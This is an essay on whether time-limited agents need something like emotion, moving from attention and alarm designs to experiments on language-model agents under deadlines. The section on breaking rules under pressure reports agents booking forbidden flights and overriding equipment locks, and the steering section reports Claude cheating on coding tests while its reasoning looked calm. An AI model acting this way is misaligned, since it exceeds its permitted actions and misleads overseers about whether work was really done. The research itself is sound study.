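A warehouse robot has a fairly short list of things to watch, but a system built to work on any kind of problem would have far more information than it could process in time. In his doctoral thesis, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, supervised by Kristinn Thórisson, Helgason (2013) argues that every real-world task has a time limit and that most AI architectures are designed on the false assumption that they will have enough computing power. He concludes that any artificial general intelligence needs attention, meaning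 a way to manage its limited mental resources.

Helgason's design has one component that ranks incoming data by relevance to the system's goals and another that ranks it by novelty. A third uses experience to rank the processes that could work on the data. The system can also shift the balance between concentrating on its goals and staying alert to other events. The design therefore selects what the agent thinks about, as emotion does, and looking for novelty should help it handle events that nobody listed in advance. Helgason evaluates the design by analysis and argument, partly using a self-driving car as an example, so it remains uncertain how well the system would meet real deadlines.

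Copycat, an analogy-making program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, uses a number called "urgency" even though it has no deadlines and its puzzles don't become harder with delay. A typical puzzle is "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Many small processes look for patterns in the letters, and the higher a process's urgency, the more likely the program is to run it next. As in NARS, urgency affects how the program divides its processing time.

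### Dangers that nobody listed

Suppose the warehouse floor starts to sag under a heavy load, and no designer or programmer anticipated this. Each design would respond differently.

| Design | What it shares with emotion | Response to the sagging floor |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities and deadlines | Urgent work takes over at once | None, because no task or signal concerns the floor |
| Pathfinder's check for late tasks | A general response when something is wrong | A reset, but only after the floor has made a task late |
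| Filter override | Commitment to a plan, with exceptions | None, unless another option is much better on a factor the agent already tracks |
| Norman and Long's alarms | A growing push and a sudden response to danger | Fast if the sag breaks an assumption that the agent monitors |
| Helgason's attention mechanism | Priority for what is new or relevant | It may notice the sag, but novelty alone does not show that the sag is bad |

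The designs react best to an unforeseen event when a general test covers it. A robot that predicts how long each trip will take can notice that its wheels are slowing, whether the cause is a sagging floor, spilt oil or a failing motor. But a robot that monitored every assumption would have no time for anything else, so somebody still has to choose which ones to check.

Someone walking across the same floor would probably jump back when it moved, even without knowing anything about warehouse construction. People have no evolved response specific to sagging warehouse floors, but they have a strong one to losing their footing. Human emotion covers many new dangers because its triggers are general, such as a sudden noise, pain or a fall. A designer can use equally general triggers, such as an interrupt whenever the robot tilts unexpectedly, and these don't require emotion.

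People also learn what to fear, and one bad fall may make a person wary of every old floor. The scheduler, the filter override and the alarms have no way to add floors to their lists after an accident. Cariani suggests in passing that a neural network might supply the factors his override tracks, which would be one way for an agent to learn new reasons to stop and think.

Emotion also fails as a warning when a danger produces none of the usual signals. Carbon monoxide has no smell and can kill people in their sleep without frightening them. People usually protect themselves with a battery-powered alarm that responds only to that gas.

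## How language-model agents respond to deadlines and pressure

Schedulers and alarms need a clock, and a language model does not have one. It is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, based only on the text so far. Unless somebody adds the time, the text does not show whether the last message arrived a second ago or a week ago. The model also does nothing between messages, so it cannot detect a long wait. Even if it counted its own tokens perfectly, it could not convert them into seconds, because its speed depends on the computer that runs it.

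This matters more when developers turn a model into an agent that can use tools, send messages and act on the replies. The world then keeps changing while the model writes. Researchers have tested such agents with deadlines, fast games and interruptions. Most of these tests used models from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Negotiating against the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of the same model negotiate under a time limit. They released the study in January 2026 and later added tests from May. One copy played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, and they had to agree on seven issues, including salary, holiday and starting date. Each had a secret table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points. Their interests conflicted on some issues, but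 on others both could gain from a trade.

The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if somebody were speaking it at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this. They learned about the deadline in one of three ways:

- Stated once: the instructions gave the total time at the start, and nothing mentioned it again.
- Countdown: each message from the other side came with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left".
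- Reminder: each message came with a note that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act with urgency, but no number.

The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in November 2025, with 100 negotiations for each condition and time limit. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the instructions stated the deadline once, and in 32% with the countdown. The gain was largest at 360 seconds, where the rate rose from 11% to 56%, while at 240 seconds it rose from 0% to 8%. The verbal reminder led to more deals than the countdown overall, and the difference was clearest at 360 seconds.

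The countdown worked mainly by making agents more likely to accept offers. For an offer of a given value under a given time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown. The offers were worth about the same with or without it, and the agents used almost the same number of words.

The same model negotiated well when its limit was a number of messages, reaching a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations with limits of five to nine messages. A typical message in the timed version had 93 words and took about 37 seconds to "speak", so a 240-second limit left room for about six messages. Agents that knew they had six messages reached a deal 98% of the time, but agents that knew only that they had 240 seconds never did. Dividing the time limit by the time per message would have made the timed problem close to the one with a message limit. However, Sehgal and colleagues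 warn that the two versions are not perfectly matched, because a message limit also removes any reason to keep messages short.

Other models varied widely. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the three time limits, and the average number of messages when the instructions stated the deadline once. "Reasoning" means the model writes out private working before it answers.

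| Model | Deadline stated once | Countdown | Messages per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
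| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

Only five of the ten differences are statistically reliable after correcting for the ten comparisons. The last column suggests why several models almost never reached a deal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, produced about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after about two messages. It negotiated far better with reasoning off.

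Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, was simply a poor negotiator in this game. Another possible explanation is that its messages were too long. When it ran without reasoning, they averaged 208 words, or about 83 seconds each, and the countdown reduced that only to 200 words, although an agent that understood its position would have written less.

When the researchers removed the speaking delay, the countdown still raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1% to 84% in 30-second negotiations. In a second, harder scenario about hiring an animator, the rate never rose above 5% even with the countdown, which is too low to tell us much. The study had no human participants, so we do not know how often people would reach a deal after hearing the deadline once.

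### Whether the reminder works like an emotion

The reminder's success looks like good evidence for an emotion analogue. The agent had an exact figure for how much time it had, but a vague reminder to hurry changed its behaviour more. Brand's patients similarly often ignored accurate warnings of injury.

But the reminder was the same at every turn, whether 350 seconds were left or 20, so it did not estimate urgency. An emotion analogue needs an appraisal as well as a tendency to act, and here the researchers had made that appraisal in advance by choosing a task in which hurrying was always right. The same reminder in a negotiation with a week left might make an agent accept a poor offer on the first day.

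The reminder also contained an instruction. An agent told "137 seconds left" still has to work out what to do, while "Act with urgency" comes much closer to specifying a policy. The result may therefore show only that the model often failed to turn a number into a policy, which is how Sehgal and colleagues interpret it. They add that the result doesn't show that models can never generate urgency for themselves.

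Their tests in May 2026 support this interpretation for one model. The instructions, which had no emotional content, told agents to estimate the time used so far from the number of words, subtract it from the total, and choose a strategy accordingly. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then reached a deal in 36% of negotiations, compared with 24% with the countdown and 2% when the instructions stated the deadline once. The agent did better when it had to make and use a rough estimate than when it was given an exact figure that it could ignore.

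The other two models responded differently. For GPT-4.1, tracking its own time raised the rate from 43% to 56%, but the countdown raised it to 70%. For GPT-5-mini, tracking lowered the rate from 16% to 14%, while the countdown raised it to 35%. Tracking still hurt GPT-5-mini when the researchers removed the speaking delay. The extra reasoning may have used up some of the time it was meant to save, though the study did not establish the cause.

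Another test repeated the original time limit at every turn without saying how much remained. This helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1-chat-latest a little but did not help GPT-5-mini, so reminders of the deadline alone do not fully explain the countdown's effect.

A better test of the emotional reading would compare the reminder with a plain rule, such as "when less than 60 seconds remain, accept any offer worth more than your outside option". If the rule worked as well, the agents would need a policy, and urgent language would be one way to supply it. The researchers could also include some negotiations with plenty of time, and show the reminder only when time was short. An agent with a useful sense of urgency would hurry when time was short and hold out for more when it had plenty.

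### Thinking while the world moves

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in three games that continue while the agent thinks. In Freeway it crosses a road with moving cars, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner who does not wait. The researchers measured time in tokens so that computer speed would not affect the results. The game advanced after every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and if the agent had not chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

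The experiments used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 answers fairly directly, while R1 reasons at length. An agent that used R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 under the lightest time pressure but 0.05 under the heaviest, because its plans were out of date by the time it acted on them. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while R1 reasoned, and the finished plan steered it into a wall.

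An agent that used V3 to choose a move at every step kept up with the game at any speed, but it lacked foresight. Its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones. In Snake, it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later.

Wen and colleagues then ran both models at once as AgileThinker. R1 plans without interruption, and near the end of each step V3 reads the unfinished plan and the latest game state, then picks a move. AgileThinker scored 0.58 under the heaviest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest levels. Its design resembles the game-playing agents of Muppidi and colleagues. Pessoa wanted emotion to help the android get a decent action out of unfinished thought, and AgileThinker does this by having a second model choose the move.

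The designer still has to decide how many of each step's tokens V3 gets. V3 can't finish choosing a move if it gets too few, but giving it too many leaves it less of R1's plan to read. AgileThinker uses a fixed share, so it can't choose to react quickly at one step and think longer at the next.

### Working to a token budget

An alternative is to give a single model a budget. The crudest method, budget forcing, cuts off the model's reasoning after a set number of tokens and makes it answer. When Wen and colleagues tried this on R1, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. R1 usually made a sensible move only when its reasoning fit within the budget, and when cut off, it mostly took no action. Telling R1 about the budget as it wrote shortened its reasoning only slightly.

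Training changes this. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. The model practises in games that keep moving while it reasons, so it loses points when it reasons for too long. Each new state of the game enters the model's text as it reasons, so it can revise its decision before it finishes. The game starts slowly, advancing every 1,600 tokens, and speeds up during training.

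They tested the trained model in games that advanced at intervals ranging from every 400 tokens to every 50. On tasks like those in training, its reward fell by 18% from the slowest games to the fastest. The reward fell by 43% for a model trained with budget forcing, and by at least 97% for one trained in games that paused until it acted. On a task that none of the models had been trained on, the reward fell by 31% with the new method and 54% with budget forcing. Budget forcing therefore worked fairly well for a model trained with it, although it was useless for R1, which had no such training. However, these were different models playing at different speeds.

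The three parts of the method help at different speeds. In Snake at 200 tokens per step, practice in moving games raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56, and seeing new states during reasoning raised it to 0.94. At 50 tokens per step, seeing new states helped little because the model had almost no reasoning to revise. The gradual increase in speed mattered more at that pace, raising the score from 0.60 to 0.85. On the unfamiliar task at the same pace, the gradual increase raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60, so some of what the model learned about hurrying was specific to familiar tasks.

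This is close to bounded optimality, with training determining how long the model thinks. Schneider and colleagues added no emotion mechanism. They also did not look inside the model, so we can't tell what internal signal, if any, makes it stop.

In these games, an agent that delays collides with something or misses an apple. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test that replays weeks of events to long-lived agents, also covers gradual urgency, because the credit an agent earns for a commitment declines over time.

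### Interrupting a model's reasoning

A model that cannot see a clock could still act in time if somebody else watched the clock and interrupted it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics and programming problems. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2, three models whose workings are open to inspection. They let each model solve a problem in full, then made it start again and stopped it between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning.

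When researchers cut off the models' reasoning and required an answer, the models behaved much like anytime algorithms, giving better answers the later they were stopped. On hard problems, however, an early interruption could make the final answer up to ten times as long, because the model kept reasoning inside the answer, so a user who needed an answer immediately would still have had to wait. Some models continued their reasoning in the comments of the code they were writing.

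In a milder version, Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer faster but let the model go on thinking. This did little harm on easy problems, but on harder ones Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. The researchers call this "panic", which they define as stopping after using less than 1% of the space the model has left for thinking. Magistral hardly changed its pace.

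"Panic" here describes what the model wrote, and nobody measured anything like fear inside it. The word still fits in one respect, since the threatened students in Keinan's study also chose answers before looking at all the options. The request set no target speed, so the model would have complied whether it saved a tenth of the time or answered at once.

Whether hurrying helps depends on whether the agent already has an acceptable response available. A vague call to hurry helped in the negotiations because the agents already had acceptable offers, so the quick response was also a good one. An agent halfway through a hard mathematics problem may not have an acceptable answer yet.

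Chain of Draft, a method that shortens a model's reasoning to compact notes, made panic more common in Qwen3-8B. The panic rate rose from 3.8% to 13.1% on problems from a demanding American school competition when the request came 30% of the way through.

The third kind of interruption gave the model new information, such as a corrected number in the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Often the model treated the correction as suspect and went back to the original problem, even though its instructions had warned it to expect updates. Adding a sentence, written as if the model were speaking, to confirm that the correction came from the user largely prevented this on the easier mathematics problems. Programming problems remained difficult, especially for Qwen3-8B.

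All the corrections in the test were genuine. In ordinary use, some interruptions are mistaken or malicious, and a model that trusted every one would be easy to mislead. Models therefore need something like Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter. The added sentence lets one message through the filter, and the researchers already know that message is true.

### Breaking rules under pressure

An agent that responds to pressure may respond in the wrong way. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, a study from March 2026, examined what agents do when they can't both reach their goal and follow their rules. They divide the sources of pressure into three types:

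- Resource scarcity: the agent has too little time, money or computing power to finish the task and all the required checks.
- Environmental friction: tools keep failing, information is missing, or a rigid rule does not fit the situation.
- Social inducement: the user stresses how terrible failure would be, pleads or gets angry, or a forbidden shortcut looks attractive.

In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning but may not book flights. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. If the user hasn't stressed the urgency, the agent explains that no permitted route exists. When the user does stress it, the agent reasons that following the strict policy would lead to failure and books a flight "as an exception".

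Jiang and Tang tested five models on 1,000 tasks involving travel, websites, software tools and medical advice, each under low and high pressure. They measured rule-following as the average share of applicable rules that an agent obeyed at each step. They counted a task as a goal success if the agent got the result, even by breaking a rule. If the task was impossible within the rules, a well-explained refusal also counted as a success.

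| Model | Rule-following, low pressure | Rule-following, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also reached its goal more often, which fits the idea that it broke rules to get results. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rule-following fell the most, reached its goal less often under high pressure.

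The study also claims that stronger reasoning makes the decline worse, but the evidence for this is weak. Rule-following fell by 0.166 for GPT-4o and by 0.104 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but GPT-4o started higher, and both fell by a little under a quarter of their starting values. GPT-4o did make better excuses for breaking rules. It mentioned the rules and explained why they should not apply, while Qwen3-8B seems to have lost track of them. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 5, how far each agent argued its way around a rule, and gave Qwen3-8B 1.6 and GPT-4o 4.6. Human raters agreed with this judge in 92% of a sample of 300 cases.

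Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations did not improve its rule-following under high pressure, which was 0.529 with the check and 0.545 without. More deliberation gave the agent another chance to justify what it was about to do. This counts against the view that reasoning is always the safer guide and that feelings cause the trouble, because the agent had reasoned its way to breaking the rule.

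Jiang and Tang report one result for high pressure that combines all three types, so we can't tell how much a deadline contributes compared with a pleading user or a broken tool. In some of the tasks, it is also debatable what the agent should do. In one medical case, a patient's condition is getting worse, no other help is available, and the agent overrides a lock on the equipment to save the patient's life. Jiang and Tang count this as a failure. Many people would want a human nurse to do the same, though they might reasonably hold a program to a stricter rule.

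Pressure isolation, a proposed remedy, calls the model twice. The first call turns the user's message and the error reports into a neutral summary, and the second plans from that summary alone. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following from 0.468 to 0.558. GPT-4o's rose only from 0.545 to 0.561, so most of its decline under pressure remained.

The remedy also conflicts with the negotiation result, where repeated calls to act with urgency led to deals. A summary that removed all urgency would protect the rules but might cause the agent to miss the deadline. The summary would have to keep facts about time, such as the hour of arrival, and drop only the pleading. But GPT-5.1-chat-latest often failed to act on such facts alone, so an agent that planned from this summary would probably also need instructions on how to use them.

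### Raising "desperation" in Claude

While all these experiments change what a model reads, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic changed the activity inside one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they first had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion.

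They then recorded the model's internal activity, which is made up of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. To find the pattern for "desperate", they averaged the activity over the stories about desperation, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a vector, a direction in which the model's activity can move. The more the activity points that way, the more strongly the model is representing desperation.

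The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. A message from somebody who had lost their savings and received an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector, though the word did not appear. In another test, a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The model had turned a number into something like an appraisal of danger, which the negotiating agents often failed to do with seconds.

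A pattern can accompany behaviour without causing it, as Sloman argued with his example of the battery and the horn. To test whether the patterns caused behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding vectors to the model's activity while it works. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activity associated with a task made the model choose that task more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose the task less often.

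The experiment most relevant to pressure involved programming. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research on OpenAI's community forum, describes the tasks as impossible. The model could pass the automatic tests only by cheating, such as by writing code that satisfied them without solving the general problem. As the researchers turned up the "desperate" vector, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Turning up the "calm" vector reduced it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Because the two vectors had opposite effects, it is unlikely that the model cheated merely because the researchers had disturbed its activity.

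With "desperate" turned up, the model could cheat while its reasoning looked methodical and composed. Turning "calm" down produced outbursts in capital letters and open remarks about cheating. Someone checking the reasoning for signs of strain would have caught only the cases where "calm" was turned down.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model contains something that serves some of the functions of emotion. It appraises a situation, ordinary language has a word for it, and it changes what the model does. Nobody designed it as a component. The model learned to represent emotions because doing so helps predict what people write, and it uses those representations when it writes as Claude. Sloman and Croucher predicted that robots would have emotional states as a by-product of having too little time. These representations are also a by-product, but of learning to imitate people.

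It is unclear whether the representation helps a model act in time. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" more likely, but in the programming tests it led to a shortcut that satisfied the tests without doing what the user wanted. The result resembles negative urgency in people. A direct test would measure the vector during a countdown to see whether it rises as time runs out, then turn it up or down to see whether the agents close more deals. A rise that led to better-timed acceptances would be much stronger evidence for a useful emotion analogue than the programming tests provide.

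The experiment shows that a particular pattern of activity affects behaviour, and the result would have been the same whether or not the model felt desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues write of "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, and the model retrieves information about earlier emotions from the preceding text. Unlike a person's dread, which can grow in silence, pressure in a model of this kind can grow only in response to something in the text, so a deadline that nobody mentions again will not make the model more desperate as time runs out.

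## Whether every agent with limited resources needs something like emotion

Schedulers, alarms and small trained networks can all make an agent act in time, and none of them looks much like fear. The argument for emotion therefore depends on its fourth premise, that any mechanism that does this job must share emotion's main features. Several writers defend a version of that premise for all limited agents, not just people. They correctly assume that a limited agent needs a way to set priorities with little computation. But they need a further argument to show that this mechanism must resemble emotion, and each gives a different one.

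### From cheap priorities to emotion

The physicist Claudius Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, starts from the premise that an agent in the real world has little information, finite computing power and very little time to decide, so it can't calculate which actions would serve it best over months or years. His example is a Stone Age tribe looking for somewhere to settle. A full assessment would cover how much game and how many roots the area will provide, and how likely a forest fire is. The tribe doesn't have the resources for that, so it heads for a place that looks welcoming, such as a savannah with patches of forest.

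The tribe clearly needs a quick, general way to judge how good a place is, but it need not be an emotion. Chess programs also have to judge positions they can't analyse to the end, and even a simple count of the pieces helps. Gros calls emotion the biological counterpart of a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its present situation. If other agents can use a value function for the same purpose, emotion is only the way animals do it.

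Gros could reply that he means something more specific by emotion. He argues that emotional control is diffuse, meaning it changes the settings of many brain cells at once instead of sending a message to particular cells. Emotions also have a preferred level of arousal, and an action that brings arousal back towards that level produces a reward signal, from which the agent learns. This definition makes the premise a substantive claim, but the savannah example no longer supports it, because a mechanism with neither property could also judge a valley quickly.

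Gros (2021) argues in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* that even enormous computing power could not settle which goals to pursue, or in what order. Forecasting a chaotic system further ahead takes exponentially more computing. Other agents are also hard to predict, and become harder to predict as their own predictions improve. On his account, an agent can use logic to analyse its options but needs emotion to weight them.

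He illustrates this with a program that chooses which game to play next. After each game, it classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the program's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The program's "character" is the mix of experiences it aims for, and it chooses games to bring its actual mix as close as possible to that target. Suppose the target is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring. If chess has given it 60%, 10% and 30%, and Go has given it 40%, 50% and 10%, it should play each half the time, because the average matches the target exactly.

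The method would work for games the designer never thought of. But a teacher who plans a week of lessons with a fixed mix of easy and hard exercises does much the same, and we wouldn't call the timetable emotional. The program also evaluates a game only after it ends, so it would not speed up if entries for a Go tournament closed in one minute. Nor does it seem to meet Gros's own standard from 2010, since boredom does not change the settings it plays with.

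Pei Wang's argument starts from the limited resources NARS has to work with. Wang and colleagues cite the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who concluded in 1995 that human-like emotional structures were possible but unnecessary for useful intelligent behaviour. They reply that advanced intelligence still needs emotion, though the emotions in NARS resemble human ones only in their roles of appraising situations and controlling behaviour. The two sides hardly disagree, because what Wang and his colleagues call "emotion" is less human-like than the kind McCarthy considered unnecessary.

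In one of their examples, NARS runs from a wolf because its rules connect being hurt with being frightened, and being frightened with wanting to run. But NARS can reason with terms that mean nothing to people, so it would run just the same if somebody replaced "frightens" with a nonsense word in every rule. Even Alvarado and colleagues, who want emotion in the architecture, say that labelling a variable "anger" does not necessarily make it emotional.

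In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argues that emotion limits what reasoning has to consider by making a few things salient. An agent knows a vast number of facts and could draw endless conclusions from them, nearly all irrelevant to what it is doing. It can't check each one for relevance, because that is the work it is trying to avoid. Fear, for example, makes a person notice exits and footsteps and not think about the wallpaper.

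This is a plausible description of people, but as an argument about all agents it leaves the selection of relevant facts unexplained. Fear can direct attention to the right facts only after something has recognized the danger, which itself requires picking out relevant facts. People can do this quickly because of evolution and experience, and a program can learn to do it through training, as did the small network that decides how long to plan in Pac-Man. De Sousa is right that some selection has to come before reasoning, but he doesn't show that only emotion can do the selecting.

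Pessoa takes the most demanding position. In the extracts on MindBlog, he takes it for granted that robots need emotion and argues about how to build it in. He says every component of the system should influence emotion and be influenced by it, and he rejects the simpler idea that emotion gives an extra boost to a particular perception or plan. In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, a republished version of his Aeon essay, he doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion to determine the personal significance of objects and actions.

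It is reasonable to want significance to affect every component, so that a robot with a low battery looks for chargers as well as planning a route to one. But a shared list of goals, with the importance and deadline of each, could give every component that information. Pessoa's evidence that emotion and thought are interlocked comes from the brain, and other agents may work differently. His design would also be hard to test, because if emotion were part of every component, nobody could compare the same robot with and without it.

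### Value functions and frightened robots

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared emotion to a value function in machine learning. With a value function, an agent can tell that a line of thought is unpromising long before reaching the end, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. Sutskever mentioned a patient, much like Damasio's, who lost his emotions and then took hours to choose his socks. He also suggested that human emotions work in many circumstances because they are simple, although hunger misleads people where food is plentiful.

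A value function would help the driver in the desert abandon a bad repair early. But an agent also has to consult it at the right moment, and a value function that ignores the time would rate a six-hour repair as highly at noon as at dawn. The comparison with emotion suggests a useful component that AI systems might lack, but it doesn't show that the component must resemble emotion in any other way.

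The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a stronger claim in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He expects agents of the kind he proposes to inevitably have an equivalent of emotions. His design includes a fixed measure of discomfort, which he likens to the source of pain and hunger, and a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort, which he likens to the source of fear and elation. If fear is a prediction of discomfort, any agent that plans to avoid discomfort will have it. This argument doesn't depend on limited resources, because an agent with unlimited time could also predict discomfort.

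Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, imagined a small battle robot meeting a much more powerful one on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025. He said it would be useful for the small robot to get scared, because it would then run away and concentrate on escaping. The robot would have no adrenaline, but Hinton thinks it would really be afraid, not just simulating fear.

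Hinton's robot needs an interrupt to make it run away and a higher attention threshold to keep it from getting distracted. He gives a good reason to build both, but he argues only that they would be useful, not that every limited agent must have them. Whether to call the result fear depends on what an emotion is. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) argues that neither a feeling nor a bodily change is essential to anger, and that a machine with general intelligence could be angry because it could make the right judgements. He excludes rage, which he thinks requires a feeling.

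### The case that emotion is only one solution

Sloman agrees that an agent with limited resources will have conflicting motives, but he thinks it can settle many of these conflicts calmly, using its preferences and the principles it has learned. A nurse with two patients, one with a sprained wrist and one bleeding heavily, knows which to treat first and may feel nothing in particular as she does it. The example fits Sloman's view that emotion is a by-product of intelligence, not a requirement for it.

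Alvarado and colleagues reply that people only seem to think without emotion, because emotion mostly operates outside awareness. That may be true of the nurse, but her choice alone is not evidence of a hidden emotion, since following a rule about heavy bleeding would explain it equally well.

Sloman also warns against using "emotion" for every preference or desire. If preferring tea to coffee counts as an emotion, then any agent with goals has emotions, and the claim that it needs them is trivial. Gros's 2021 paper has this problem when it suggests treating the desire for money as another emotion. *Analysis of a model of emotions* comes close to the same problem. It describes theories in which emotion helps to decide between conflicting goals, and recommends giving a system several basic needs, some more important than others. But the differences in importance could settle many of the conflicts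 without any emotion.

If limited agents can manage without emotion, people may have it because their ancestors did. Natural selection only modifies existing brains. This explanation requires only that one workable solution evolved and persisted. It doesn't depend on the old picture of a rational human brain sitting on top of a reptile's, which Alvarado and colleagues say later research has superseded, because most activities involve all parts of the brain.

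Gros calls it "utterly wrong" to see emotion as a leftover from our animal ancestors, because emotions contribute to survival. But a useful feature can still be an accident of history. Nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in the human eye and behind them in an octopus's eye, so neither arrangement is necessary for sight.

Gros also points out that the range of emotions seems to grow with intelligence. Flies show something like anxiety, but it is hard to imagine them feeling pride. He concludes that an AI at or above the human level would need an even finer range of emotional states than people have. However, animals share ancestors, and a complicated social life could have increased both their intelligence and their range of emotions, so the pattern is weak evidence about a machine with a different history. Alvarado and colleagues quote Daniel Dennett in support of emotion,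 but he was more cautious than Gros and wrote that an embodied robot "would be well advised" to have artificial emotions.

### Which features limited computation requires

*Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018) proposes studying emotions through their typical features and their effects on behaviour, leaving conscious experience aside. We can test the fourth premise the same way. Human emotion is typically fast, approximate, wide in its effects, persistent and hard to overrule, and a limited agent might need only some of these features.

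An agent needs a mechanism that works in time, but how fast it must be depends on the deadline. A robot about to fall down the stairs has a fraction of a second. The engineers with the failing dam have six months, so a monthly inspection would be fast enough, but even a careful annual one would be too slow.

Fully calculating how to direct thought is often intractable, so an agent with limited resources will have to rely on estimates. Some parts of the problem can still be calculated exactly. For example, an agent with a clock can find the time left before a train leaves by simple subtraction, and has no reason to rely on a feeling of dread instead. Even when an agent must guess, it doesn't have to make the same mistakes as people.

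**Effects on the whole system.** Gros explains why emotion affects so much of the brain at once. He cites a count of about 7,200 dopamine cells in one small region, the substantia nigra, each with about 370,000 connections. So few cells with so many connections are well suited to broadcasting a change. In his model, the activity of a brain cell is

1/(1 + e^(θ − βr))

where r is the input, θ is the threshold and β is the gain, or how strongly the cell responds. If θ is 2, doubling β from 1 to 2 raises the activity of a cell with an input of 2 from 0.50 to 0.88. A cell with no input stays at 0.12. One signal can therefore strengthen whatever the brain is already responding to, without identifying it.

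This is an efficient way to control billions of cells, and MicroPsi's modulators apply the same idea to a program. But a computer can also address its components separately. For example, a delivery robot that is running late can spend less time comparing routes without becoming less careful about pedestrians. Limited computation therefore makes a few global settings attractive but not necessary.

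An agent's response to danger needs to last as long as the danger does. A predator that disappears behind a bush is still dangerous, so an animal that calmed down immediately might be eaten. By staying alert, the animal also avoids having to work out every second whether the danger has passed. A robot could do the same by recording that it saw a predator two minutes ago and should stay away for another ten. Human emotion matches the length of the danger only roughly, and fear often outlasts it. A driver may still be shaking long after avoiding a collision, because the body takes time to recover. Alvarado and colleagues add that staying aroused for too long can make people ill.

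### Why an agent should obey its own alarm

Being hard to overrule is the most distinctive of the five features, and the hardest to derive from limited computation. Frijda called this control precedence in *The Emotions* (1986). A speaker with stage fright may know that the audience is friendly and still find it hard to think about anything except leaving. Frijda did not think this priority was absolute. Most angry people don't hit anyone, he thought, because an emotional impulse usually triggers a second impulse to consider the consequences.

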